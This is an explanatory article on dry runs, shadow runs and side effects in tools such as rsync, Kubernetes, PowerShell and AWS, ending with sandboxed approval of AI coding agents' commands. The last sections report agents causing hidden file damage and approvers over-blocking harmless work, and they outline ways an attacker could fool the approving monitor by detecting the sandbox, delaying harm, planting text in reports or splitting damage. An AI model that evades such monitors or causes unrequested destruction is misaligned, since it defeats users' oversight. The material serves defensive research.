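# Dry runs and shadow runs of automated systems: what a guarantee of no side effects requires

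## What do dry runs and shadow runs promise, and what counts as a side effect?

A dry run reports what an operation would do and should leave no lasting effect. System administrators use dry runs before they delete files, install software or change server settings. The phrase seems to come from American fire brigades, which practised turning out without pumping water. In a shadow run, a new system processes real inputs alongside the one already in service, and its operators record its outputs but do not use them. The live system is the one whose outputs take effect, and the candidate is the new system, model or rule on trial.

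The most familiar dry run is that of rsync, a program that copies files between disks or computers. Its --delete option removes every file from the destination that is not in the source, so someone who types the two folders in the wrong order can lose a backup. The manual therefore recommends trying the command with --dry-run first, which lists the files rsync would copy or delete without changing any of them. Warne, a programmer, built the same option into an application that generates reports every weekday, uploads them to an outside file server and sends notification emails. With --dry-run, the application prints the steps it would take in each phase. He used the option nearly every day because he considered it "safe to run without thinking".

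A bank that screens card payments for fraud can use a shadow run to test a new model. The live model scores each payment, and the bank blocks the suspicious ones. The candidate model scores a copy of every payment, but its scores are saved in a table and don't affect any payment. Some months later, once customers have reported the frauds, analysts can count how many each model would have caught. *Shadow Testing*, a page in Microsoft's engineering playbook, describes this arrangement for web services. Both versions receive the same traffic, users get only the old version's responses, and engineers compare the two sets of responses.

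Public agencies can also use shadow runs. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a trial in which a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness within twelve months, while the existing process still decided who received rental assistance. Between September 2022 and August 2023, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services.

### What they are not

A test environment is a separate copy of a system. It differs from a shadow run in its inputs, which are usually invented or old data, and the difference matters in practice. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared shadow runs with tests in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Both were used to check upgrades for embodied agents, AI systems that act through a body such as a robot's. The sandbox tests caught many faults, including an average of 24 departures from policy per repetition of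 the experiment, but missed every case of unstable retries. The shadow runs found 8 of those per repetition, and 17 more departures from policy. These counts come from one experimental set-up, so they are better evidence that such faults exist than of how common they are.

In a gradual release, or canary release, the new version serves a small share of the traffic, and those users receive its answers, including any wrong ones. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts shadow mode before the canary in its sequence of deployment steps. In shadow mode, the old controller still acts, and the new one only logs what it would have done.

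A replay feeds stored data from an earlier run through a system again. Replaying an AI agent's run can have side effects. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions step by step and reads the results. Each action is a tool call, a request by the model that the surrounding software carries out, such as running a command or sending a message. *NovaFabric* (2026) presents a system for recording and replaying agent runs. In its default replay mode, the model's answers come from storage, so the replay incurs no model fees and repeats those answers exactly, but the tool calls still go to the live environment. If the original run sent a message, the replay can send it again unless separate restrictions on changes prevent it.

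An undo reverses an effect after it has happened. Databases do this with a rollback, which discards a transaction (a group of changes that the database applies all together or not at all) and restores the earlier state. A rollback can serve as a dry run if it happens before anyone else could see the changes. Once others can see them, undoing them is too late to prevent side effects, such as a file being missing for an hour before it is restored.

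*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, a system that sits between a coding agent and the command line. CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files. It then runs the proposed command inside the container, holds back the output, and gives an approver a report of what the command did. If the approver consents, the container keeps its new state, so the command runs exactly once. A rollback can reverse changes that stayed inside the container but can't retrieve data that has already left, so CAPER switches off outbound network access.

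People also confuse operations that have no side effects with idempotent ones. An idempotent operation has the same effect whether it runs once or ten times. Deleting a file is idempotent, but the deletion is still a side effect.

### The boundary and the commit point

The effect boundary is the line that effects must not cross during a dry or shadow run. In CAPER it is the container, but in other systems it may be a database transaction or the edge of a network. The commit point is the step after which an effect is visible outside the boundary.

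*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition for AI agents, in which a side effect commits when it becomes durable or externally visible and can no longer be rolled back automatically. An edit to a scratch copy of a file commits when the system promotes the copy to the real workspace, and a message commits when the system dispatches it. The system can discard either one before it commits. Afterward, someone may still be able to reverse the file edit by hand, but nobody can make the recipient unread the message.

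Whether an event counts as a side effect depends on where we choose to draw the boundary. A temporary file written inside a container is a change for other programs in that container, but it has no effect outside, provided the container is fully isolated and is discarded afterwards.

### Two promises

A dry run comes with two promises, both stated in the rsync manual. The first is that the trial run makes no changes. The second is that its itemised list of changes is "supposed to be exactly the same" as in a real run that follows, and the manual calls any difference a bug, barring trickery and operating system failures. The second promise concerns fidelity, meaning how closely the result of a dry or shadow run matches what the real run would have done. The manual also states limits to this fidelity, such as statistics on bytes sent that are too small because a dry run sends no file data.

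The promises are independent. Suppose a folder holds three files that are missing from the backup. A program that prints "nothing to copy" and stops has no side effects, but its report is worthless. A program that copies the three files and then prints their names has perfect fidelity, but it has changed the backup. Real tools are less extreme, but they do give up some of one promise to keep more of the other.

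A simulated installation with apt-get, the installer of the Debian operating system, is not fully faithful to a real one. It does not take the lock that keeps other programs from changing the same data during a real installation. Debian's *apt-get.8.xml*, the source text of the manual, explains that the state of the system could therefore change while the simulation runs. An ordinary user may also lack permission to read parts of the configuration, which distorts the result further. The program prints a notice to this effect, with the advice "don't depend on the relevance to the real current situation". Geissert (2011), in *apt-get lies when using --dry-run and 'source' command together*, reported that the notice can itself mislead, because it also told users they would need administrator rights for the real run when the command he was simulating needs none.

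Certbot's dry run, by contrast, has some side effects because it has to go through much of a real renewal to find out whether one would work. Certbot obtains the certificates that browsers use to verify a website. Its dry run requests a test certificate from a staging server and doesn't save it to disk. According to Certbot's documentation, however, the dry run may reload the web server and temporarily change its configuration files. By default, it also runs the administrator's "pre-hook" and "post-hook" commands, and a typical pre-hook temporarily shuts down the web server. An older help text, Certbot's *cli help*, describes the option as "not completely side-effect free".

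The same promises apply to a shadow run. It should have no noticeable effect on the live system or its users, and the recorded outputs should be the ones the candidate would have produced if it had been the live system.

### A definition that depends on who is looking

Every program that runs changes something, if only by using electricity, warming a processor and taking up time that another program could have used. A workable definition of "side effect" therefore has to exclude some changes, and it needs a principle for deciding which.

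In a discussion of the web's basic protocol, Kaphan (1995), an engineer at Amazon, defined a side effect as a change that affects the future behaviour of the server and its environment "as detectable by users and user agents" (a user agent is a program such as a browser). Lines in a log file and last-accessed dates on files therefore do not count. He recognised a weakness in this definition, which is that someone could write a script that performs financial transactions according to the number of characters in a log file, giving the log line consequences that users can detect.

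His definition rightly mentions a detector, but the counterexample shows that the detector has to be specified. So, for dry and shadow runs, a side effect is a change the run causes, other than its own report, that a named observer outside the run could detect. An observer may be a person, a program or an organisation. If a run has no side effects, the world looks the same to the named observers, apart from the report, as if the run had not happened.

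Computer security has had a mathematical form of this idea for decades. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference. They model a system as a machine that starts in a fixed state and receives commands from users one after another. Each command may change the state, and the state determines what each user sees. Write w for any sequence of commands, D for the commands that belong to the dry run, and w − D for the same sequence with those commands deleted. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the sequence w. The dry run does not interfere with a group of observers O if

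out(w, u) = out(w − D, u), for every sequence w and every user u in O.

If Anna creates a file and makes a dry run of its deletion, and Ben then lists the folder, his list must be the same as it would have been without the dry run. Because the condition covers "every sequence", Ben must also see no difference after any later series of commands, including a script of the kind that Kaphan imagined. A single sequence in which he does see a difference refutes the claim.

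Goguen and Meseguer remark that users can presumably also get information outside the system, but they do not attempt to describe how. Their model therefore omits a run's duration, unless somebody includes it in the outputs. Because commands run one at a time in the model, it also cannot represent an event that lasts only as long as the dry run, unless the run is split into a start and an end.

### Hard cases

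The log line is the mildest case, and most engineers would side with Kaphan and ignore it. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* points out that even requests HTTP defines as safe may leave entries in a server's log. But some organisations have a legal duty to record every access to certain data, a problem raised on a web architecture mailing list in 2007 under the heading *State, when to use GET, and accountability*. For an auditor of such an organisation, a dry run that reads a patient's file is an access like any other, so the log line is a side effect, but omitting it would be worse. Warne's application raises the same issue in a small way, because its dry run logs on to the outside file server and lists the files there, so that server's operator can see that someone connected.

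A warmed cache is harder to classify. A cache keeps recent results at hand so that the next request for them is faster. *Checking Observational Purity of Procedures* (2019) uses the example of a procedure that computes factorials and stores the latest result in a private variable. The procedure changes its memory but always returns the same answer for the same number, so callers who look only at answers can't distinguish it from a procedure with no memory. Callers who also time the responses can tell the two apart. The difference in timing may matter in a shadow run, because a candidate that looks up each customer just before the live system does can make the live system appear faster than it is.

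A dry run can use up part of a quota without changing any file. If an outside service allows a company 100 requests an hour and the dry run makes 40, a real job that needs 70 in the same hour will fail. The job's owner sees this effect of the dry run, although he may never learn the cause. One remedy is to send trial requests to a separate server with separate limits, as Certbot does by default with its staging server.

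A dry run can cause skipped identifiers because many databases assign invoice or order numbers from a counter that a rollback does not reverse. The counter keeps its new value because other transactions may already have used later numbers. If a dry run creates invoice 1042 inside a transaction and rolls it back, no invoice remains, but the next real one is number 1043. The gap matters to an accountant who has to explain every missing number, though not to customers.

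A lock is gone when the run ends, so comparing the system before and after does not reveal it. But someone who tried to install software in the meantime and got an error message has still noticed. The definition of a side effect therefore has to cover what observers could detect during the run as well as afterwards. Debian took some time to settle this for apt-get. Klode (2010), in *apt-get -s should not lock when not root*, closed a complaint that the simulation required administrator rights to take a lock, although it was not going to modify anything. The fix removed the side effect but made the simulation less faithful, a limitation the manual now documents.

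Programs can also use locks to leak information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program so that it cannot pass its input to anyone but its caller. He showed that even a program that can only open and close files can send a stream of bits to an accomplice, who checks whether each file is free. A program can also send a message by varying how heavily it loads the machine, which the accomplice detects as changes in the machine's speed.

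Lampson also listed the bill for computing time, since whoever receives it learns something about the run. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits but doesn't remove it. For most dry runs, the more ordinary concern is that somebody has to pay the bill. If a shadow run copies all traffic to a second environment, the cost of that environment appears in the organization's accounts even if no user notices the run.

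A query can reveal a secret without changing anything on the machines that the run's owner controls. Suppose a company plans to launch a product under a new name, and the dry run of its launch script checks with an outside registrar whether the matching web address is free. The script buys nothing, but the registrar now knows the name. This is worse than a stray file because a rollback can't undo it and the owner may never find out, since, as Lampson observed, a leak generally gives no indication that it has occurred.

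He concluded from this that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. By the same reasoning, a dry run that calls an outside service can guarantee no more than the service does. CAPER blocks the connection to the outside service and reports the attempted destination, the process responsible and the files that the process had already read.

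The last case is the person who reads the preview and acts on it. Suppose a programmer sees in a dry run that a report would be missing, and corrects a date in the settings so that it will appear. The run has then caused a change in the world. This should not count as a failure, since people make dry runs in order to act on them. The definition therefore exempts the run's own report, but only for the readers the run was meant for.

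In the homelessness trial, a shadow run produced the list of 100 names. If a caseworker had seen the list and called the people on it, some of them might have avoided homelessness, and the count of 22 would no longer have measured what the model could predict. A shadow run's guarantee of no side effects therefore has to specify who may read the outputs.

### Naming the observers

In nearly all of these cases, two people could disagree about whether the run had a side effect and both be right, because they have different observers in mind. A claim of "no side effects" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the observers.

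Published claims often omit this. Microsoft's page says shadow testing has "zero impact" on production because the candidate works on a replicated copy of the traffic. Copying the requests leaves the originals to the live system, but the candidate could still write to a database that the live system reads, or use up a quota that the two share. Formal methods do not remove the difficulty either. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the noninterference specifications of several formally verified systems and found that they differed, often in small ways that made it harder to tell what each proof meant for security. A correct proof may therefore cover a different set of observers than the reader expects.

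A claim that covers every possible observer is impractical. Lampson considered total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program, and rejected it as "quite impractical", since even a request to the operating system can leak information. A useful claim identifies the observers who could be harmed or misled and specifies what they might notice. For rsync, the claim could be that no user of the destination disk will find a file created, altered or deleted. For Warne's reporting application, it would be that recipients of the reports and mails will see no difference, but the operator of the file server will see a login.

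## How must an operation be built for its dry run to be real?

Programs use Amazon Kinesis Data Streams to pass records, such as clicks on a website, to one another. Until September 2026, Kinesis had no dry run. To check whether their program had permission to write to a stream, developers would often send a record that was deliberately too large, according to AWS's *Amazon Kinesis Data Streams now supports a dry run feature* (2026). Kinesis checked permission before size, so a size error meant that the program had permission. But if AWS raised the size limit, Kinesis could accept the record and deliver it to every program that read the stream.

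The risk was realistic. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature* (2026) describes a developer's tests on a Kinesis stream that rejected any record above 1,048,576 bytes, while AWS's reference documentation listed a maximum ten times as large. Kinesis also has no command for deleting a single record, so a test record that was accepted would stay until the stream's retention period ended.

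### Why the caller can't do it alone

A caller decides only what request to send and whether to send it. Everything after that, including the commit point, happens inside the operation. Suppose an operation has ten steps and the eighth saves the change. The caller can trigger either all ten steps or none. Only the operation, or something that contains it, can run the first seven steps and stop before the eighth.

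Kinesis's own size check stopped the write, so the oversized record is not a counterexample, even though the caller got Kinesis to stop early. The caller was assuming that AWS would leave the check where it was.

A dry-run flag is text in the request, and it prevents side effects only if code on the receiving side reads it and acts on it. A dry run is enforced if the operation or its container prevents the effects, and asserted if it rests on a statement, such as a prompt, a label or a flag, that no component enforces. An enforced dry run and an asserted one can look identical to the person who types the command.

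A careful caller can skip the dangerous calls without any cooperation from the services involved. Many scripts do this with a line such as "if this is not a dry run, send the payment". The payment service never receives a request, so it can't change anything.

This is true, and it may be enough for the person running the script. From that person's point of view, the script is itself an operation, and it has stopped before its own commit point. Warne's reporting application can show that a report would be missing without uploading anything. But skipping the payment also skips everything the payment service would have done before taking the money, such as checking that the card is still valid and that the script has permission to charge it. A real run is likely to fail at these points, and the dry run doesn't test them, so the caller avoids side effects by giving up fidelity where it matters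 most.

The caller also has to know which calls have side effects, which requires knowing how somebody else's operation works internally. A call with a harmless name such as "get quote" may reserve stock for fifteen minutes.

### Kubernetes, step by step

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. It is a good case to study in full because its developers published both their design proposal and documentation of what they built.

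A Kubernetes user writes a description of what should exist, such as three copies of a web server, and sends it to a component called the API server, which checks it and saves it in a database. Other programs, called controllers, watch the database and start or stop programs on the machines until what is running matches the description. Saving is the commit point, because nobody else can see the description until it is saved, and the controllers begin to act on it only afterwards.

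To make a dry run in Kubernetes, the caller adds the parameter `dryRun=All` to a request that creates, replaces, patches or deletes something. The API server first checks that the caller has permission to make the change for real, because there is no separate permission for dry runs. An administrator who wants a trainee to preview changes must therefore also allow the trainee to make them.

The request then goes through the same processing as a real one. The API server fills in default values for anything the user left out. If the request is a patch, the server merges it with the existing description. A series of checks called admission controllers then examines the result, and some of them alter it, for example by adding a company's standard security settings. The dry run differs from a real request only at the end. According to Kubernetes' design proposal, *KEP-576* (2018), the request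 reaches the storage layer marked as a dry run, and the storage layer saves nothing but reports success. It still returns an error if the user tries to create something that already exists or update something that doesn't. The user receives the description as the server would have saved it.

A single switch at the storage layer could stop a dry run from saving anything, but it could not prevent the side effects of several built-in admission controllers. The one that enforces quotas, for instance, deducts a request from a team's allowance while checking it. If a later check refuses a real request, the deduction is tolerable because another process periodically corrects the count. But a stream of dry runs, none of which saves an object, could overwhelm that process. The proposal therefore let admission controllers check whether a request was a dry run, and called for the developers to review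 all the built-in ones and change those that had side effects. Its examples included the quota controller, one that limits the rate of events, and one that creates missing namespaces (the compartments into which users divide a cluster).

The remaining difficulty was code that the Kubernetes developers didn't control. An organisation can add its own checks as webhooks, which are separate web services that the API server calls during admission. A webhook might record every request in an inventory system, and the API server can't prevent that once it has made the call.

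Kubernetes therefore requires each webhook's configuration to declare its side effects in a field called sideEffects, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. The value None means that calling the webhook never has side effects. NoneOnDryRun means that calling it may have side effects, but that the webhook suppresses them when the message it receives is marked as a dry run. If a dry run would reach a webhook whose field has neither value, the API server fails the whole request without calling the webhook.

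The proposal described a simpler field, called dryRunnable, which could only be true or false. The field that the developers eventually adopted separates webhooks that are always harmless from those that are harmless only when they receive the flag, so an administrator can see where a lost flag would do damage. The proposal would also have left most server-generated values, such as random names and unique identifiers, empty in a dry run. The current API fills them in, with a warning that the real run will probably produce different ones. The empty fields seem safer to me, because a reader of reports would see at once that a value was missing but might copy a plausible identifier.

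Kubernetes can't check whether a declaration is true. If a webhook is declared as having no side effects (`None`) but writes to an inventory anyway, the dry run changes the inventory and the user sees nothing unusual. Kubernetes enforces the guarantee only within the API server's own code, and beyond that the guarantee depends on the declarations being accurate.

### What refusal costs

Refusing a request inconveniences users. In *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a thread on the forum of the software company Elastic, a user reported that Kubernetes rejected his dry runs because one of Elastic's webhooks "does not support dry run". The configuration listed the side effects of all nine webhooks as "Unknown". A reply explained that one of Elastic's two installation methods omitted the sideEffects field because it had to work with old versions of Kubernetes that did not recognise the field.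 The other method filled it in correctly. The webhooks were apparently fit for dry runs all along and lacked only the declaration.

A missing declaration can also stop software whose users never typed a dry-run command. In *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support*, Koski reported that Istio, a program that manages network traffic in a cluster, could not finish setting itself up. Istio validates the existing infrastructure as it starts, and Koski tentatively concluded that a webhook installed by Juju, a deployment tool, interfered with this step. A developer could not at first reproduce the fault, but Juju's maintainers rated the bug as high in importance and released a fix.

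In both cases the failure was visible, and somebody reported it. If Kubernetes had called the webhooks whose side effects were undeclared, most of those dry runs would probably have been harmless, but nobody would have known which ones were harmful.

### Dry runs on the client and on the server

Kubernetes also has an older, weaker dry run. Users normally send their requests through a command-line program called kubectl. With the option `--dry-run=client`, kubectl prints the object it would have sent instead of sending it. In this mode kubectl is the careful caller from the objection above, and the dry run is safe for the cluster.

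Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) lists what a client-side dry run misses. The server's validation doesn't run, so errors that only the server can detect, such as an invalid name for a custom resource type, go unnoticed. The user also doesn't see the defaults the server would fill in, the changes webhooks would make, or how the server would merge a patch, including the order of entries in a merged list.

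The option --dry-run used to give users the client-side version, and the stronger version had a separate option, --server-dry-run. The developers concluded that people had trouble finding --server-dry-run, although it often did what they expected of a dry run. They replaced both with a single option that makes users choose where the run should stop by setting its value to "client" or "server".

Even the server-side dry run covers only the description to be saved. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, from Knative, a project that builds on Kubernetes, notes that no controller acts and no program starts during such a run. Knative doesn't look up the program's image (the packaged file it starts from) either, so a misspelt image name can pass the dry run and fail in the real one.

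### PowerShell, Ansible and EC2

In PowerShell, Microsoft's command language for administrators, the dry-run option is -WhatIf. A programmer makes a function accept -WhatIf by adding the attribute SupportsShouldProcess, and must then put each change inside a test that calls ShouldProcess. In a dry run, ShouldProcess prints a description of the change and returns "false", so the code inside the test doesn't run.

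The attribute alone doesn't prevent changes. If a function has the attribute but deletes a file directly, without calling ShouldProcess first, it will accept -WhatIf and still delete the file. Microsoft's *Cmdlet.ShouldProcess Method* tells developers to declare support if, and only if, they call ShouldProcess before making changes.

Marquette, in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, advises putting the ShouldProcess check as close to the change as possible, so that setup and validation still run and the user sees any errors they produce. He also warns about the -Force option, which script authors often add to suppress confirmation prompts. If the condition is "-Force is set, or ShouldProcess agrees", PowerShell skips the ShouldProcess call whenever -Force is set, so running the command with both -Force and -WhatIf makes a real change.

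Ansible configures remote machines by working through a list of tasks, called a playbook, and each task uses a module that does one kind of job. With the option --check, modules that support the dry run report what they would have changed. Modules that don't support it "report nothing and do nothing", according to Ansible's *Validating tasks*. TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes* points out that the common modules for running arbitrary commands don't support it.

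This is safe, but it leaves a gap in the report. If four of a playbook's ten tasks run custom commands, a clean dry run may cover only the other six. A task whose conditions depend on an earlier task's result may also produce no output. Ansible also lets a playbook's author mark a task with "check_mode: false", which makes it run for real even under --check. There can be good reasons for this, such as when a command only reads a version number that later tasks need. But the person who runs --check may not have written the playbook, and they can't rely on the option to prevent side effects until they have read every task.

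EC2, the part of Amazon's cloud that rents out virtual servers, has a much narrower dry run. AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2* explains that a call with the DryRun parameter completes the authorisation check but not the operation. This lets an administrator find out whether a user could shut down a particular server while leaving it running. The dry run tests only permission, so a request for a new server may pass it and still fail because Amazon has no free machine of the right type.

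EC2 reports a successful dry run as an error. Under AWS's *dryRun*, it returns DryRunOperation if the caller has permission and UnauthorizedOperation otherwise. This is awkward, but it keeps a program from treating a dry run as a completed operation. Kinesis adopted the same convention, but in the Classmethod test, Amazon's command-line tool returned exit code 254 whether the permission check had passed or failed, so a script that checks only the exit code can't tell the two results apart.

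The Kinesis dry run checks more than EC2's. According to AWS's *Test your permissions and request inputs with dry run*, it also validates the parameters and confirms that the stream exists, though it doesn't check permission to use an encrypted stream's key. After 176 dry runs, Classmethod's developer read the stream from the beginning three times and found no records. But AWS bills these dry runs at the same price as real requests. It also limits them to one per second per stream, separately from the limits on real traffic. In contrast, AWS states that dry runs of its key management service count against the same quota as real requests, so a burst of trial decryptions could cause a real one to fail.

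### A script that closes accounts

Consider a script that closes dormant customer accounts. For each account it marks the account as closed in a database, calls a billing service to cancel the subscription and refund the balance, and puts a farewell email in a queue. The script has a --dry-run option, and its core looks like this:

```
def close_account(account, dry_run):
    database.close(account, dry_run)
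    billing.cancel_and_refund(account)
    email_queue.add(account, "Your account is closed")
```

When the dry-run flag is set, the database layer makes the change inside a transaction, records that it succeeded, and rolls it back. The other two calls never receive the flag.

An employee runs the script with --dry-run on 200 accounts to see whether the list is right. The script prints "200 accounts would be closed. No changes saved." The employee checks the database and finds all 200 accounts still open. Meanwhile, the billing service has cancelled 200 subscriptions and paid out 200 refunds, and the mail program has begun sending the queued emails.

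The result is worse than an accidental real run, which would have left the company's records consistent. The database still lists 200 accounts as open, but nobody is paying for them, and their owners have an email saying the accounts are closed. If the employee is satisfied with the report and starts the real run, the customers get a second email and perhaps a second refund.

The database layer was the only component that obeyed the dry-run flag, which made the mistake harder to find. If it had ignored the flag too, the employee would have seen closed accounts and reported the problem.

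### Four rules for the design

The repair of the script follows from the argument about callers and from the designs above.

The dry run should stop each of the three effects just before its own commit point. The database layer already does this. The billing service should look up the subscription, calculate the refund and check that it is allowed to pay it, then stop before recording anything. The email code should fill in the template and check the address, then stop before adding the message to the queue. If the queue is a table in the same database and the script adds the message within the same transaction, the rollback will remove the message.

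A designer may have reasons to stop the dry run earlier, as EC2 does. Less code then runs, so there are fewer places where a side effect can occur. The dry run is still real if its report makes clear how far it went.

An operation must pass the dry-run flag to everything it calls. The script's main fault is that two of its three calls lack the dry_run argument, and neither the language nor the tests detected the omission. One precaution is to make dry_run a required argument of every function that can change something, so that a call without it fails at once. Relying on automatic inheritance is riskier. PowerShell normally passes -WhatIf to the commands a function calls, but not when one script module calls a function in another, and Marquette recommends passing it explicitly each time. A called service must also pass the flag on, as when the billing service calls a bank.

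An operation must declare whether it supports dry runs, because a caller can't safely find out by trying. Some services discard parameters they don't recognise. OpenStack's *EC2 API*, an independent service that accepts the same kind of requests as Amazon's, lists the DryRun option as unsupported. If a service like this discards the option, a trial request to shut down a server shuts it down. The calling program must be able to read the declaration before the call, and it must treat a missing declaration as "unknown" rather than "none".

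A dry run should fail closed, meaning that the system refuses the request when it can't guarantee no side effects. If the billing service has declared no support for dry runs, the script should stop before the first account and name the billing service as the reason. Kubernetes likewise refuses dry-run requests that involve undeclared webhooks. The command `kubectl diff` shows the difference between the current state and the result of a server-side dry run. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-491* (2020), it displays no difference if the server doesn't support dry runs.

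Kubernetes does not follow this rule everywhere. If someone types "?dryRun" and forgets "=All", the API server makes the changes for real. A server that failed closed would reject the incomplete parameter.

Refusal is sometimes stricter than necessary. The script could skip the billing call, as Ansible skips modules that don't support dry runs, and continue to the email. This is defensible if no later step depends on the billing service's response and the report includes "billing not tested" for each account. If the email must state the refund amount, the script can't preview it faithfully, and refusing is better. The remaining option is to run the billing call inside something that can hold back its effects.

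## How can effects be held back when an operation has no dry run of its own?

Suppose the billing service in the account-closing script has no dry run. The employee can still try out the script if something around it contains the effects. What works depends on where the effects go. A change to a single database is easy to contain, a change to a computer's files is a little harder, and a message to another company may be impossible.

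### Rolling back a database transaction

The script's database layer already uses the easiest method, which is to run the statements in a transaction and then roll it back. Because every statement really runs, the employee learns how many rows each one would change and whether it would break any of the database's rules. Other users never see the changes.

A rollback doesn't undo some effects. It leaves the skipped identifiers mentioned earlier, which come from counters called sequences in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. It also doesn't reverse any calls the database made to outside programs. The transaction locks the rows it has changed until it ends, so a long dry run during working hours can delay the live system.

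A rolled-back run can also appear to succeed when the real run would fail. PostgreSQL lets a designer postpone some checks until the commit, such as whether the customer named in an order exists. A transaction that rolls back skips those checks unless the script runs them early. In MySQL, a statement that alters a table immediately commits the open transaction, so a rollback at the end of the script can't undo that change or the ones before it.

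### Running in a snapshot with the network off

Many operations change files as well as databases. A system can contain the file changes by running the operation on a snapshot of the files and discarding the result. Copying every file would be slow, so most systems use copy-on-write. The snapshot initially shares all its data with the original, and the system copies a piece of data only when a program first writes to it.

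CAPER, which runs a coding agent's command before an approver decides on it, uses this method. Each snapshot typically took about a third of a second and added 407 bytes of storage. CAPER also keeps the network off. Isolation can be broken, as OpenAI reported happened in its July 2026 tests.

*Shall We Approve?* explains the need for CAPER with the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and compiles a program again. A file in the project called the Makefile determines what `make clean` deletes. In one project it deletes a folder of build files, and in another the source code and its entire history, so an approver who reads only the command can't tell what will be deleted.

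While the command runs, a tracing program logs the command's requests to the operating system. The median log is 62.5 kilobytes and consists mostly of routine events, so CAPER condenses it into an effects report of about one kilobyte. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to the network and any text the command printed. For short text files, it includes the changed lines. It links both printed text and connection attempts to the files the process had read beforehand. It also lists every successful read of a password file or private key, even if no output followed, and counts the events it leaves out.

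The approver is a separate language model that reads the effects report, the user's request and the conversation so far. If it blocks the command, CAPER starts a fresh container from the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, a user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command would also have deleted three tables. The effects report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

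The snapshot and tracing add about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver's decision adds about three seconds more, with or without the effects report.

### Judging from text, predictions or observations

CAPER's developers tested it on the 682 tasks in the SABER benchmark that involve only shell commands. In each SABER task, an agent receives a legitimate request, but the obvious way of carrying it out does harm, such as leaking a password. With CAPER, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent had no approver and 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems.

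The percentages cover only the tasks, fewer than 682, on which every system received a final verdict. The developers corrected SABER's scoring rules, which had counted some harmless commands as harmful. Under the original rules, CAPER's figure was 9.0% and the best existing system's was 16.0%, so the correction doesn't explain CAPER's lead. However, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with CAPER (48.6%) than without any approver (57.4%).

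A second benchmark tests whether an approver can tell harmful commands from harmless ones. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as formatting code, with a tool that comes with the project. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file not mentioned in the request. Each dangerous task also has a harmless version with the same request and command, but there the tool does only its job, so blocking the command is a mistake.

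The developers gave the same approver three kinds of evidence:

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A language model made the predictions by reading the command and the files it referred to, and following further references up to three levels deep. The model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every twin whose tool was compiled.

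Predictions seem to prevent more harm than observations, but the difference is 4 tasks against 8, and each system ran each task only once, so it could be due to chance. The difference in false blocks, 63 twins against 1, is far too large to be chance. The approver that relied on predictions was often uncertain and blocked whenever it was, which prevented harm but also stopped most of the harmless work.

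Needless refusals can also make people less safe by leading them to switch the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. In 80 of them, automatic approval of the agent's actions was among the causes. Some of these users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

Observed effects are useful only if the report is detailed and the approver understands it. In tests of CAPER, removing the changed lines from the report raised harm from 7.8% to 13.7%, because an overwritten file then appeared only as a file whose size had changed. With a weaker language model as the approver, observed effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

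### Letting the agent undo its own changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's files. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS stores the new version elsewhere and shows it to the agent in place of the original. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state. Only the user can commit the changes to the real files. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can also prompt the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

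Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the task. For example, one deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but considered it normal for a deployment. The user could still have rejected these changes before the commit.

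YoloFS did worse in CAPER's tests, where 35.3% of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm. Of the 66 tasks in which the agent undid something, 3 ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. With YoloFS, the agent that proposed the command also judged its effects, whereas in CAPER a separate approver judges them before the changes become permanent.

On SABER, slightly more harm remained with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approver (19.7%). *Shall We Approve?* attributes this to passwords that an agent can't take back once it has sent them. That explains why undoing didn't help, but not why it would increase harm. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the two results came from different agent programs.

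The CAPER comparison reproduces only part of YoloFS. It includes the lists of changes and the undo commands, but it blocks nothing and scores the files as they stood before the user's review. The 35.3% is therefore the share of harm that the agent failed to catch, and a user who read the list of changes carefully might have caught much of it.

### What CAPER can't guarantee

The CAPER paper lists several limitations besides the fact that a rollback can't reverse effects outside the container. CAPER examines only shell commands, so if the agent overwrites a configuration file with its editing tool, CAPER doesn't check the edit. If the file contains harmful code, CAPER does observe the code's effects when a later command runs it.

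The effects report describes a single run. For an allowed command, this is less of a problem than for an ordinary dry run, because CAPER keeps the result of the run that the approver judged. But the same tool may behave differently on a later run if it depends on the date or chance. An attacker could exploit this by writing a tool that detects the sandbox or delays its harm. The attacker could also plant text in the report to mislead the approver, or divide the damage among several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER in these ways.

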